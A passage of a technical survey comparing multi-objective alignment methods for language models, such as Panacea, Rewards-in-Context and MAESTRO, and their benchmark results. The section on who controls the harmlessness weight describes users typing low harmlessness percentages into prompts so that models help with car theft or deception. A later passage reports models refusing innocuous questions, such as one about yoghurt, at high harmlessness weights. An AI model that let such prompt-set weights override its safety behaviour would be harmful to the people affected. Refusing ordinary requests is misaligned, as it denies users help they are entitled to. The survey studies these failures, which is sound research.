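Reinforcement-learning researchers have several ways to relax a strict priority order among objectives. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an absolute threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, from a slack, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest route. In the example above, a slack of 1 on the first objective would select (2,2). The method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) optimises the first objective, then improves the second while holding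 the first within a small tolerance. For mathematics, a developer could ask for the shortest answers that keep accuracy within one percentage point of the best.

A developer can also build the order of priority into the reward, which needs one training run and no experts. When Liu, Dong and colleagues reduced the weight on length to half the weight on correctness, a seven-billion-parameter model still kept to the length limit about as strictly, because brevity was easier to learn. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

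### One student holds one trade-off

Distillation also gives up the ability to adjust the balance between objectives without retraining, which weight averaging and output mixing offer. SMOPD's student learns one fixed mixture, and LMOPD's student learns one fixed order. Neither student takes the preference vector $w$ as an input, so the developer can reuse the teachers but must distill a new student for each balance, or 11 students for 11 settings.

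This matters less for domain experts, but when objectives conflict on the same prompt, the developer has to choose the trade-off before training the student. LMOPD offers particularly coarse control because three objectives can be ordered in only six ways, and an order doesn't specify how much accuracy a user would give up for a shorter answer.

The loss isn't inherent in distillation. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, had already distilled a mixture of experts for simulated robots and other control tasks. Their method, DiME, repeatedly calculates a slightly improved version of the current policy for each objective. If $q_k$ is the improved policy for objective $k$, the next policy minimises

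$$\sum_k w_k\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_k\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Up to a constant, this equals the forward KL from the weighted average of the experts, so at equal weights it matches SMOPD's distillation loss. The main difference is that DiME recalculates its experts as the policy improves, while SMOPD's teachers stay frozen. DiME also limits how far each expert can move from the current policy, so multiplying a reward by ten doesn't increase its influence, whereas it would in a weighted sum of rewards.

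In another version, Abdolmaleki and colleagues gave the student the weights as an input and varied them during training. They tested it on learning from recorded data, where the two objectives were to earn more reward and to stay close to the recorded behaviour. After the same number of training steps, one student performed about as well across the range of trade-offs as separate students trained for each trade-off.

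## One model that takes the trade-off as an input

A conditioned model takes the preference vector $w$ as input along with the prompt, so one set of parameters gives a different policy for each trade-off. A developer trains the model once and can then change the trade-off by changing $w$.

### How one network can hold a whole front

In most of these methods, each training step draws $w$ from some distribution $p$, gives it to the model and rewards the response with the same weights. This maximises the weighted reward averaged over preferences:

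$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[J_w\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)\big)\big]$$

The model learns to use $w$ only if doing so raises this average. Suppose a list of animals, given in answer to the question about hunting for fun, scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a careful answer scores 0.7 on both. If $h$ is the weight on harmlessness, the weighted scores are $1-h$ for the list, $h$ for the refusal and always 0.7 for the careful answer. The list is best when $h$ is below 0.3, the refusal when $h$ is above 0.7, and the careful answer in between.

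If training draws $h$ evenly between 0 and 1, a model that follows this rule gets an average reward of 0.79. A model that ignores $w$ can get at most 0.70, by always giving the careful answer, so in this example training gives only 0.09 more reward for using the weights. Lee and colleagues prove that, in general, the best policy that ignores $w$ is the one for the average preference.

### Target scores in the prompt

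In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) condition the model on scores instead of weights, using only supervised fine-tuning. They score each response in a dataset with every reward model, rescale the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write them into the prompt. The model learns to reproduce the response. Poor responses are useful too, because they teach the model what low-scoring responses look like. After training, a user asks for high scores in the prompt.

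Few responses in the dataset score highly on every objective, so a second stage creates more. The model generates 20,000 responses to prompts that request the maximum score on all objectives but one and a random score on the other. A filter discards any response that falls below the 70th percentile on all objectives, and the model trains on the rest, along with original examples that pass the same filter.

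The developer also needs a rule for turning $w$ into target scores. Yang and colleagues request the maximum score for any objective with a weight of at least $1/M$ and scale down only the others. Moving every target up its range in proportion to its weight would set mediocre targets for both objectives when two are weighted equally. The example below uses scores from −2 to 2.

| Preference | Targets with the proportional rule | Targets with the adjusted rule |
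|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (1.2, −1.2) | (2, −0.4) |

The adjusted rule gave better trade-off fronts in the reported tests. It requires knowing the range of each reward, and it can produce a target combination of rewards that no response achieves, so the model has to extrapolate.

Supervised fine-tuning also limits how far the model can improve, because the model learns to imitate responses from the dataset or its own filtered samples. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, found that Rewards-in-Context spread its policies along the front early in training but then stopped improving.

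### Weights inside the adapter

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put $w$ into the model's parameters. For each weight matrix they adapt, the new matrix is

$$W=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top+s\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\,u_{k+i}v_{k+i}^\top$$

$W_0$ is the frozen original weight matrix, and each product $u_iv_i^\top$ is a learned rank-one change to it. The first sum contains eight changes that apply whatever the preference, with learned strengths $\sigma_i$ (singular values). The second contains one change per objective, and the preference vector $w$ sets its strength. During training, the developer draws a new $w$ for each batch and inserts it into every adapted matrix.

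The learned factor $s$ is needed because the $\sigma_i$ typically lay between 0.00001 and 0.01, far below a preference weight such as 0.5. When Zhong and colleagues replaced $s$ with fixed values from 1 down to 0.00001, every value gave a much worse front. The method works with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. It needs no reward ranges for weighted sums, but the Tchebycheff version needs an ideal point. Changing $w$ at inference only requires resetting $M$ numbers per matrix.

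*Conditional Language Policy* (CLP; Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) also works in parameter space. Like rewarded soups, CLP keeps a set of parameters for each objective and mixes them according to $w$, but it trains the sets jointly on many sampled preferences. According to Gupta and colleagues, the objectives can share some of these parameters with little loss in performance, and also including $w$ in the prompt can make the model easier to steer.

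The earlier two-parameter model shows how joint training can help. Training both endpoints together on evenly drawn preferences moves them from (0,0) and (1,1) to about (0.36,−0.09) and (1.09,0.64).

| Method | Each reward at equal weights | Reward 1 with all weight on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of separate experts | −1.25 | 0 |
| Jointly trained endpoints | −0.83 | −0.17 |
| Separate policy for each preference | −0.80 | 0 |

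Joint training recovers most of the performance lost in the middle of the trade-off range but performs slightly worse at the ends. It can't recover all of the lost performance because the mixed parameters still move along a straight line as $w$ changes, while the best policies lie on a curve.

The disadvantage of CLP is that a server has to mix parameters for each new preference vector. Gupta and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computing resources when every request has its own weights. The approach remains in use. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) also trains adapters together, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts such conditioning mechanisms to control how sensitive a model is to risk.

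### Weights as text

The remaining methods put $w$ in the prompt and don't change the architecture. At inference, they need one ordinary model and a few extra input tokens.

Gupta and colleagues' method, MO-ODPO, prefixes each prompt with the name and weight of every objective. The model writes two responses, the reward models score them without seeing the prefix, and the response with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one in a DPO update. Suppose response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and response B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A is preferred when helpfulness has more than about 55% of the weight, and B is preferred otherwise. The model learns to follow the weights from pairs like this one, but not from pairs in which one response is better on both objectives, because that response is preferred at every $w$.

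DPO uses only which of the two totals is higher, so a reward with a wide range could determine almost every comparison. Gupta and colleagues therefore rescale each reward to a range of roughly 0 to 1, which requires knowing its bounds.

*One Model for All* introduces MOC, which marks the weights with special tokens and trains on eleven fixed preference vectors, from (0,1) to (1,0) in steps of 0.1. Besides the weighted reward, its objective has a penalty that ties the average rewards $\bar r$ to the weights:

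$$\max_\theta\; c_1\,w\cdot J-c_2\max\big(0,\;\text{MSE}(\bar r,w)-\phi\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference and $\phi$ is a tolerance. MOC sets $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training using an approximation of the shortest-gradient calculation that takes little compute, much as PAMA does. The penalty can help where the front is nearly straight and a weighted sum would jump to one end. In a small game about dividing time between fishing and gathering wood, MOC's policies followed the requested proportions, while separate weighted-sum policies tended to favour one activity.

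But the penalty compares rewards directly with weights, so it depends on the rewards' scale. At equal weights, a policy with average rewards of (0.5, 0.5) has no penalty, while one with (2, 2) has an error of 2.25 despite being better on both objectives. A developer has to put the rewards on a scale where matching the weights makes sense.

MOC's evaluation uses Kendall's tau to check whether a model follows $w$ at all. Tau measures how closely the order of the achieved trade-offs matches the order of the requested ones, with 1 for a perfect match. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, and Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91. But tau ignores how far apart the achieved trade-offs are, so eleven nearly identical policies in the right order would also score 1.00.

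MOC also showed no obvious degradation on preferences absent from training. The paper suggests this holds even for preferences that differ significantly from the training set, but with two objectives and training preferences spaced 0.1 apart, no preference can be more than 0.05 from one the model had seen.

MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' method, gives the model the trade-off as a plain sentence with percentages, followed by a description of each objective. It trains the model with PPO, so the size of a reward difference matters as well as its direction.

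| Method | Where $w$ enters | Training | Needed beforehand | Extra cost at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward ranges and a rule from $w$ to scores | A few tokens |
| Panacea | Singular values of adapters | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning | Ideal point, for Tchebycheff only | Resetting a few numbers |
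| CLP | Mixture of parameters | Joint training on sampled preferences | Which parameters to share | Mixing parameters for each new $w$ |
| MO-ODPO | Text | DPO on the model's own responses | Reward bounds | A few tokens |
| MOC | Special tokens | PPO with a penalty | Rewards on a scale comparable to the weights | A few tokens |
| MAESTRO | Text | PPO with adaptive sampling | No reward ranges | A few tokens |

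The last row needs a qualification because MAESTRO's policy trains on the raw weighted rewards, so an objective with a wider scale still has more influence than its stated percentage.

### Which preferences to train on

Most of these methods draw $w$ from a Dirichlet distribution or something similar. A Dirichlet distribution produces random weights that add up to 1 and has one setting, $\alpha_i$, per objective. If all the settings equal 1, every preference vector is equally likely. Lower settings favour lopsided preferences, such as 95% to 5%, and higher ones favour nearly equal weights. Objectives with larger settings get more weight on average.

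The choice changes how much the model gains by reading $w$. The table shows the hunting example under three settings, first with a careful answer that scores 0.7 on both objectives and then with one that scores 0.9, as might happen when the objectives conflict less.

| Setting for both objectives | Draws with over 70% on one objective | Gain from reading $w$, careful answer at 0.7 | Gain, careful answer at 0.9 |
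|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 0.144 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.012 | below 0.001 |

With a setting of 5, most preferences are near the middle, where the careful answer is best. If the objectives conflict only mildly, the model gains almost nothing from using the weights and may learn one compromise for all of them. With a setting of 0.5, a careful answer that scores 0.7 is best in only 26% of draws, so the model may learn only to answer fully or refuse.

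Gupta and colleagues observed both failures. On helpfulness and harmlessness, low settings produced a model that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summarisation, high settings produced a model that made nearly the same trade-off whatever the weights. Their best settings were 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second.

Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal on HH-RLHF. Of the settings 0.5, 1 and 5, the highest worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness, where 0.5 restored it. How strongly the objectives conflict may explain this. On responses from a model trained for neither objective, the harmlessness and helpfulness scores had a rank correlation of −0.65, compared with −0.35 for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues elsewhere call humour and helpfulness the more conflicting pair, although they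 measured a stronger conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness. A developer could measure the correlation between two objectives' scores before training, but two pairs of objectives are too few to derive a rule.

### MAESTRO's adversary

MAESTRO adjusts the settings during training instead of fixing them. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

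The policy maximises the weighted reward, while an "adversary", which is just the vector of settings $\alpha$, moves towards preferences where that reward is low. Average reward can hide poor results for such preferences. If a change raises the reward by 1 point for 90% of preferences and lowers it by 1 point for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.8, even if that 10% already had the lowest rewards.

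Each iteration begins with an update to the adversary:

1. Draw eight preference vectors from the current distribution and generate a response for each.
2. Replace each reward with a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how it compares with the rest of the batch, so that no objective dominates through its scale. Combine these scores with $w$ to get a return $R_j$ for each response.
3. Calculate, for each objective, whether returns were higher when its weight was higher:

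$$g_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\big(R_j-\bar R\big)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big)$$

4. Multiply each setting by a factor that lowers it if $g_i$ is positive and raises it if $g_i$ is negative:

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}$$

$B$ is the number of responses, $\bar R$ is their average return, and $\eta$ is the step size, which is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three. The policy then takes an ordinary PPO step on 64 prompts, with preferences drawn from the updated distribution.

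Suppose both settings are 1 and a simplified batch has four preferences: (0.9,0.1), (0.1,0.9) and two at (0.5,0.5). The two lopsided preferences have returns 0.1 above average, and the two balanced ones 0.1 below. Both $g_1$ and $g_2$ are about −0.026, so both settings rise by about 0.26%, which makes balanced preferences slightly more likely. One pass over the 30,000 BeaverTails training prompts takes about 470 such steps. If $g$ stayed the same throughout, the settings would more than triple.

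A distribution over preferences changes gradually and keeps some variety. Always training on the single worst preference would be simpler, but that preference could jump from one step to the next. MAESTRO also keeps each of the distribution's settings between 0.001 and 100, which stops the distribution from shrinking to one point.

The rule's weakness is that it targets preferences with low returns rather than those where the policy falls short of the best achievable return. In the hunting example, even a perfect model earns 0.7 at equal weights and 1 at either end, so the adversary would keep moving towards the middle although the model had nothing left to learn there. The middle is also where the model has the least incentive to use $w$. Measuring the shortfall instead would require the best achievable return for every preference, which a full series of separate runs would provide.

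### Ablations and transfer

This weakness seems to have mattered little in the cases tested. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. Its advantage over the best fixed setting was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness, and much larger for humour and helpfulness, where no fixed setting covered the whole front. All three fixed distributions used the same setting for both objectives, so the test didn't include lopsided ones. Trying three fixed settings would also take roughly three training runs, compared with one for MAESTRO.

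Rescaling rewards by their known ranges, instead of comparing them within the batch, produced almost the same fronts, and so did changing how sharply the comparison separates responses. Removing the description of the objectives from the prompt had a larger effect, because the model then covered less of the ends of the front.

The KL penalty may need adjusting for a conditioned model. If the model ignores $w$, each of the $M$ objectives has only $1/M$ of the weight on average, while the penalty keeps its full strength. Lee and colleagues therefore divided the penalty by $M$, and the fronts improved. They also raised the limit on how far the policy could move from its starting model, which may account for part of the gain.

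Lee and colleagues tested transfer by taking a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changing only the prompt, to ask for a balance of humour and helpfulness. They also tested the reverse. The trained models covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the starting model did with the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow a stated preference, rather than learning a mapping for one pair of objectives.

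That conclusion may be too strong. Both pairs include helpfulness, so only one objective in each was new. The humour reward favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, and refusals are also brief. A model that had learned to shorten its answers as the weight on helpfulness fell could therefore do fairly well on both pairs without using the content of either description. A test on two new objectives unrelated to length would distinguish between these explanations.

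### What the guarantees assume

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front under two assumptions. The first is that the model can reach the best possible weighted reward for every preference, and the second is that, for any given preference, the available policies can represent every distribution over responses. Both assumptions are demanding for a small adapter, and the first already contains most of the conclusion, though the paper calls them easy to satisfy. With two objectives, Panacea's adapter has ten adjustable directions per matrix, only two of which depend on $w$.

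Lee and colleagues make the weaker assumption that one conditioned model can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return for every preference. They prove that such a model is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best solution to the max-min problem, but they don't prove that it exists or that training will find it. They also cite researchers outside language modelling who prefer a population of policies because conditioning scales poorly with the number of objectives.

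Panacea's largest test had ten objectives, such as humorous, formal and concise, and evaluated 715 preference vectors. It used supervised fine-tuning on examples of each style and measured performance by the loss on those examples. The test shows that one adapter can blend many styles but is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning with ten conflicting rewards.

A model may also fail to follow the weights. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO with adapters on LLaMA-2-7B, the front stayed collapsed after four rounds of training. They suggest the method depends on how much the starting model's responses already vary on both objectives, and note that the original work trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer. Gupta and colleagues obtained a good spread with a smaller model from the same family, so size may not be the main reason. They acknowledge that stated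 weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

Lee and colleagues warn that a model that ignores $w$ can still have a small difference in return between the best- and worst-served preferences, so it appears to serve all preferences about equally well. Checking the spread of the front, or reading responses at opposite weights, is a more reliable way to detect this failure.

### Who controls the harmlessness weight

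When harmlessness is one of the objectives, whoever sets $w$ can give it less weight. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users may request harmful reward levels through the prompt. They say that all conditional training methods share this risk, and they recommend additional checks and filters.

Published examples show how the weights change a model's answers. Zhong and colleagues asked Panacea about ways to steal a car. It declined to answer with all the weight on harmlessness, but with all the weight on helpfulness it answered and added advice on keeping a car secure. Gupta and colleagues asked three models about using a false identity to get a job at a bank. All three declined at 80% harmlessness. At 80% helpfulness, MO-ODPO advised against it and explained the risks, but a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of prefix began to help with the deception.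 The same weights can therefore be much less safe in one model than in another.

Zhong and colleagues justify adjustable weights with the example that children need extremely safe assistants, while chemists understand the hazards and need helpful ones. This argument works if the service knows who is asking, but a preference vector is not evidence that the user is a chemist. If the weights are set by a text prefix, users can also type their own percentages into a message, and the model has learned to act on such text.

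Combined experts have the same problem. In a rewarded soup, putting all the weight on helpfulness loads only the helpfulness expert. In Kong and colleagues' example, the gate for full helpfulness produced the reply that began to explain a network attack. Mixing outputs is even riskier if users can choose negative weights.

A developer who runs the model on a server can set the harmlessness weight and let users adjust only the rest. This protection is lost if the model's parameters are made public. A stronger option is to train only on preferences that give harmlessness a weight of, for example, at least 50%, so that the model never receives reward for disregarding it. A user could still request a lower weight, so the developer would have to test how the model behaves outside the trained range.

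A high minimum also makes the model less useful. Lee and colleagues found that, at high harmlessness weights, models trained on HH-RLHF refused innocuous questions, including one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, while a separate harmlessness model penalised them.

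## How the methods compare on language-model tasks

Four papers provide most of the side-by-side results. Three introduce methods described above: Bone Soups (Xie and colleagues), Evolutionary Soups (Kong and colleagues) and MAESTRO (Lee and colleagues). The fourth, *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), introduces a method that trains a separate model for each preference by supervised fine-tuning. Each model trains first on 100 existing responses whose reward scores are near the dataset's Pareto front and close to the requested balance, then on 50 generated responses.

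The table lists the methods from best to worst. MORLHF is weighted-sum training with one policy per preference, and MOD mixes the experts' next-token probabilities. Higher values are better, but values can be compared only within a row.

| Paper | Base model | Objectives | Measure | Order of finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Hypervolume | Bone Soups 1.24, MOD 1.08, rewarded soups 1.06, Rewards-in-Context 0.45 |
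| Same | LLaMA-2-7B | Helpfulness, humour | Hypervolume | Bone Soups 1.24, rewarded soups 1.12, MOD 1.09, Rewards-in-Context 0.66 |
| Same | LLaMA-2-7B | Summary quality, faithfulness | Hypervolume | Rewards-in-Context 1.23, Bone Soups 1.12, MOD 0.62, rewarded soups 0.61 |
| Same | T5-large | Factuality, relevance | Hypervolume | Bone Soups 0.35, rewarded soups 0.28, MORLHF 0.27 |
| Gu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Hypervolume | ParetoHqD 0.75, Rewards-in-Context 0.63, MODPO 0.51, MORLHF 0.38, rewarded soups 0.36, MOD 0.35 |
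| Kong and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Helpfulness, safety (BeaverTails) | Mean weighted reward | Evolutionary Soups 0.776, MOD 0.751, rewarded soups 0.750, HoE 0.743, MORLHF 0.709, Rewards-in-Context 0.491 |
| Same | LLaMA-2-7B | Harmlessness, helpfulness, humour | Mean weighted reward | MORLHF 0.746, Evolutionary Soups 0.732, rewarded soups 0.701, MOD 0.700, HoE 0.690, Rewards-in-Context 0.671 |
| Same | LLaMA-2-7B | Three summary scores | Mean weighted reward | Evolutionary Soups 0.730, MOD 0.670, rewarded soups 0.665, MORLHF 0.659, HoE 0.640, Rewards-in-Context 0.585 |
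| Lee and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Harmlessness, helpfulness (BeaverTails) | Hypervolume | MAESTRO 10.59, Bone Soups 9.48, rewarded soups 8.79, Panacea 7.72, Rewards-in-Context 6.60 |
| Same | LLaMA-2-7B | Humour, helpfulness (BeaverTails) | Hypervolume | MAESTRO 8.87, Bone Soups 6.98, rewarded soups 5.54, Rewards-in-Context 4.55, Panacea 4.46 |
| Same | LLaMA-2-7B | Summary quality, faithfulness | Hypervolume | MAESTRO 1.48, Bone Soups 1.47, Rewards-in-Context 1.32, rewarded soups 0.92, Panacea 0.79 |

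### Results that hold across papers

In nine of the eleven rows, the method the paper introduces wins. Researchers know their own method best and usually tune it most carefully, so the ranking of the other methods is often more informative.

Bone Soups beat rewarded soups in both papers that tested the two. Lee and colleagues, who had no stake in either method, put Bone Soups at a slight disadvantage. They fixed the share of each expert's main reward at 0.7 and omitted a final step that pushes the merged model further from its starting checkpoint, because the released code tuned that step on data overlapping with the training set. Bone Soups still beat rewarded soups on all three pairs of objectives, which is the closest thing to an independent replication in the four papers. However, the front collapsed on the assistant task when the share was 0.6, the value that Xie and colleagues selected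 for question answering.

Rewarded soups and MOD perform almost identically. In seven tests across three papers, MOD leads in four and rewarded soups in three, never by more than 3%. The theoretical advantage of mixing outputs therefore hardly appears in practice, and MOD has to run every expert for each token. The results may be so close because the experts are adapters that stay close to their starting model. For small changes, a network's token scores are nearly linear in its weights, so averaging the weights has almost the same effect as averaging the scores.

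Two other methods did worse when rival groups ran them. Li and colleagues found that HoE covered nearly the whole front, but when Kong and colleagues tested it, its mean weighted reward was lower than that of plain weight averaging on all three tasks. Gupta and colleagues got a well-spread front with MO-ODPO, but Lee and colleagues got a collapsed one, even after trying several learning rates, preference distributions and penalty strengths. HoE's poor result comes from a single run and MO-ODPO's from a different kind of base model, so neither is enough to judge the method.

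### Why Rewards-in-Context moves up and down

Xie et al. and Gu et al. both compared Rewards-in-Context with rewarded soups on HH-RLHF, using the same base model, the same two reward models and the same limit of 128 tokens per response. Xie et al. found that Rewards-in-Context had less than half the hypervolume of rewarded soups, whereas Gu et al. found that its hypervolume was 75% higher than that of rewarded soups.

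Collapsed responses from the reinforcement-learning baselines probably explain much of the reversal. Gu and colleagues counted a response as collapsed if it repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. By that test, 31% of responses collapsed for rewarded soups, 35% for MORLHF, 50% for MOD and 7% for ParetoHqD. In one example, the MORLHF model's whole answer was the word "What?" repeated a dozen times.

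The ParetoHqD paper attributes the collapsed responses to weighted sums, which it says expose a model to conflicting patterns. In its own ablation, however, ordinary fine-tuning on the entire dataset produced a model with 36% collapsed responses. Fine-tuning on 100 examples picked by weighted sum gave a rate of 6.7%, almost the same as the 6.1% for the first stage of ParetoHqD. Choosing a small, high-scoring training set therefore removed most of the collapse, with or without a weighted sum. MORLHF starts from a model fine-tuned on the entire dataset, so the baselines seem to have started from a damaged model, and their low hypervolumes are weak evidence against reinforcement learning or merging.

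Rewards-in-Context came second even though 42% of its responses collapsed into repetitive text. The reward models evidently gave such text fairly high scores, so hypervolume did not reflect the problem.

In the BeaverTails test by Kong and colleagues, Rewards-in-Context failed differently. They publish two numbers for each policy, the weighted sum of its rewards and its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point, both on rewards scaled from 0 to 1. With two objectives, these are often enough to work out the separate scores. A request with 90% of the weight on safety gave a weighted sum of 0.178 and a largest shortfall of 0.809. If $a$ is the helpfulness score and $b$ the safety score, then

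$$0.9(1-b)=0.809,\qquad 0.1(1-a)=1-0.178-0.809=0.013$$

so $b$ is about 0.10 and $a$ about 0.87. The same calculation at equal weights gives 0.06 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness. The model kept giving helpful, unsafe answers and almost ignored the request for safety.

In Xie and colleagues' summarisation tests, Rewards-in-Context had the highest hypervolume, but only six of its eleven policies were on its own front. It also ordered only 82% of preference pairs correctly, compared with 100% for the merging methods. A user would therefore get high scores but could not reliably control the trade-off. Gu and colleagues also found that the method's summarisation front was poorly spread.

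### Why separate training sometimes loses

In three of the four papers, some method beats weighted-sum training in at least one numerical comparison, even though weighted-sum training optimises each policy for exactly the preference it will serve. In the fourth, Lee and colleagues describe MAESTRO as matching or exceeding weighted-sum training, but they show the MORLHF results only in plots.

The simplest explanation for MORLHF's lower hypervolume is that its front has too few points. In the question-answering tests by Xie and colleagues, it had only two or three, compared with nine to eleven for the merging methods. If the true front were a quarter circle with radius 1 and every policy were optimal, the hypervolume with the reference point at the centre would be 0.74 for eleven evenly spaced preferences, 0.65 for five and 0.50 for three. MORLHF's small deficit of 0.27 to 0.28 against rewarded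 soups could easily come from this alone. In the plots, Bone Soups is close to MORLHF on one pair of objectives and ahead of it on the other two pairs.

Gu and colleagues used five preferences for MORLHF and eleven for most other methods. On the quarter circle, this difference would lower MORLHF's score by about 11%, far less than the 40% by which it trailed Rewards-in-Context. MORLHF still beat both rewarded soups and MOD, with fewer than half as many policies.

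In the BeaverTails test by Kong and colleagues, some MORLHF runs failed. With all the weight on safety, MORLHF has the same training target and listed PPO settings as the safety expert used in rewarded soups, so the two should perform about equally well. But the MORLHF policy scored 0.65 on safety, while the expert scored 0.96. The MORLHF run with 90% of the weight on safety did even worse, scoring 0.54 on safety and 0.02 on helpfulness.

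Another MORLHF run, trained with 40% of the weight on helpfulness and 60% on safety, had excellent results, with a weighted sum of 0.737 and a largest shortfall of 0.263. These add up to 1, so one of its two scores must be at the top of the scale. That score is almost certainly safety. If so, its helpfulness score was 0.34, and the policy was safer than the one trained for safety alone, and both safer and more helpful than the one trained with 90% of the weight on safety.

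Evolutionary Soups also benefits from a selection step in this comparison. It gives each user the gate with the best recorded rewards for their preference, while each MORLHF policy serves only the preference it was trained for. If a developer kept just two MORLHF policies, the 40:60 one and the one trained only for helpfulness, and gave each user the better of the two, the mean weighted reward would be about 0.82, compared with 0.776 for Evolutionary Soups. This calculation slightly favours MORLHF by selecting policies on their test scores, but it suggests that MORLHF lost because of unreliable training and the lack of a selection step.

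On the assistant task, MORLHF has the highest mean but scores lower than rewarded soups when harmlessness gets all the weight (0.717 against 0.761). Again, the two methods have the same training target at that point, so the gap must come from the training runs rather than from separate training itself.

Mixed rewards may also make training steadier, as Xie and colleagues found when training the experts for Bone Soups. But that doesn't explain failures at weights such as 10:90, which already mix two rewards.

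Non-convex regions, or dents, in the front are a less convincing explanation. Kong and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both point out that weighted sums can miss these regions. But weighted-sum training maximises mean weighted reward, so dents can't explain a loss on that measure. Gu and colleagues built a dataset with a dent in its front, and weighted sums selected no training examples from the dent. However, that experiment tested the selection of individual responses, not reinforcement learning, where a policy can spread its probability over several responses.

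### Combined experts or a conditioned model

The results of the two 2026 papers seem to conflict on which approach comes closer to separate training. Combined experts come closer in Kong and colleagues' tests, where Evolutionary Soups reaches 98% of MORLHF's mean weighted reward on the assistant task and exceeds it on the other two. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the conditioned model MAESTRO comes closer, outperforming both ways of averaging experts.

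The papers' results don't contradict each other, because neither paper includes the other's strongest competitor. Kong and colleagues tested only one conditioned model, Rewards-in-Context, which uses supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues tested weight averaging but not MOD, HoE or Evolutionary Soups. Both teams found that rewarded soups beats Rewards-in-Context when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

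Comparing Evolutionary Soups and MAESTRO by their leads over rewarded soups doesn't show which is better either. On BeaverTails, Evolutionary Soups beats rewarded soups by 3% in mean weighted reward, and MAESTRO beats it by 35%. But the two papers use different reward models and scales, and the size of a percentage lead depends on where zero lies on the scale.

Conditioning a model on preferences does not by itself guarantee better results than weight averaging. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Panacea and Rewards-in-Context, which both use conditioning, did worse than rewarded soups on the two BeaverTails pairs. MAESTRO's advantage was greatest for the users each method served worst. With harmlessness and helpfulness, the lowest weighted reward at any preference was 0.76 for MAESTRO, 0.41 for Bone Soups and 0.29 for rewarded soups. MAESTRO also beat Bone Soups at each of three learning rates,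 so its advantage is less likely to be due to a poorly tuned baseline. The evidence favours MAESTRO over weight averaging on these tasks, but no test directly compares it with a well-trained gate.

### How the measure changes the winner

The choice of reference point can determine which of two closely matched methods scores higher. An example is the comparison between the earlier front, with policies at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), and a method that produces a single balanced policy at (2.4,2.4).

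| Reference point | Three policies | One balanced policy |
|---|---|---|
| (−1,−1) | 13.00 | 11.56 |
| (0,0) | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| (0.5,0.5) | 3.25 | 3.61 |

Moving the reference point by 0.5 reverses the hypervolume ranking. A distant reference point favours wide fronts because the policies at the ends then cover much more area. Lee and colleagues base their reference point on the worst scores in the comparison, so adding one very poor method would change every method's hypervolume and could change the ranking.

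Rescaling a reward doesn't change the hypervolume ranking if the reference point is rescaled too, since every area is multiplied by the same factor. But it can change which policy has the higher weighted reward. With equal weights, a policy with rewards (3, 1) scores 2 and one with rewards (1, 2.5) scores 1.75. Doubling the second reward changes these scores to 2.5 and 3.

The two measures can also rank the methods differently on the same data. On the summarisation task, Lee and colleagues found that Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods but the highest mean weighted reward. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume but came third on mean weighted reward.

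Kong and colleagues scale each objective between the lowest and highest scores of any method, so one unusual policy can set the scale for the rest. On the assistant task, Rewards-in-Context scored 1.0, the best of any policy, on both harmlessness and humour when asked for 60% of one and 40% of the other. At 80% and 20%, its weighted score dropped to 0.56. The 60/40 outlier leaves even the harmlessness expert with a scaled harmlessness score of 0.76, compresses the differences between the other methods, and reduces the influence of harmlessness on the average.

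### Single runs and old models

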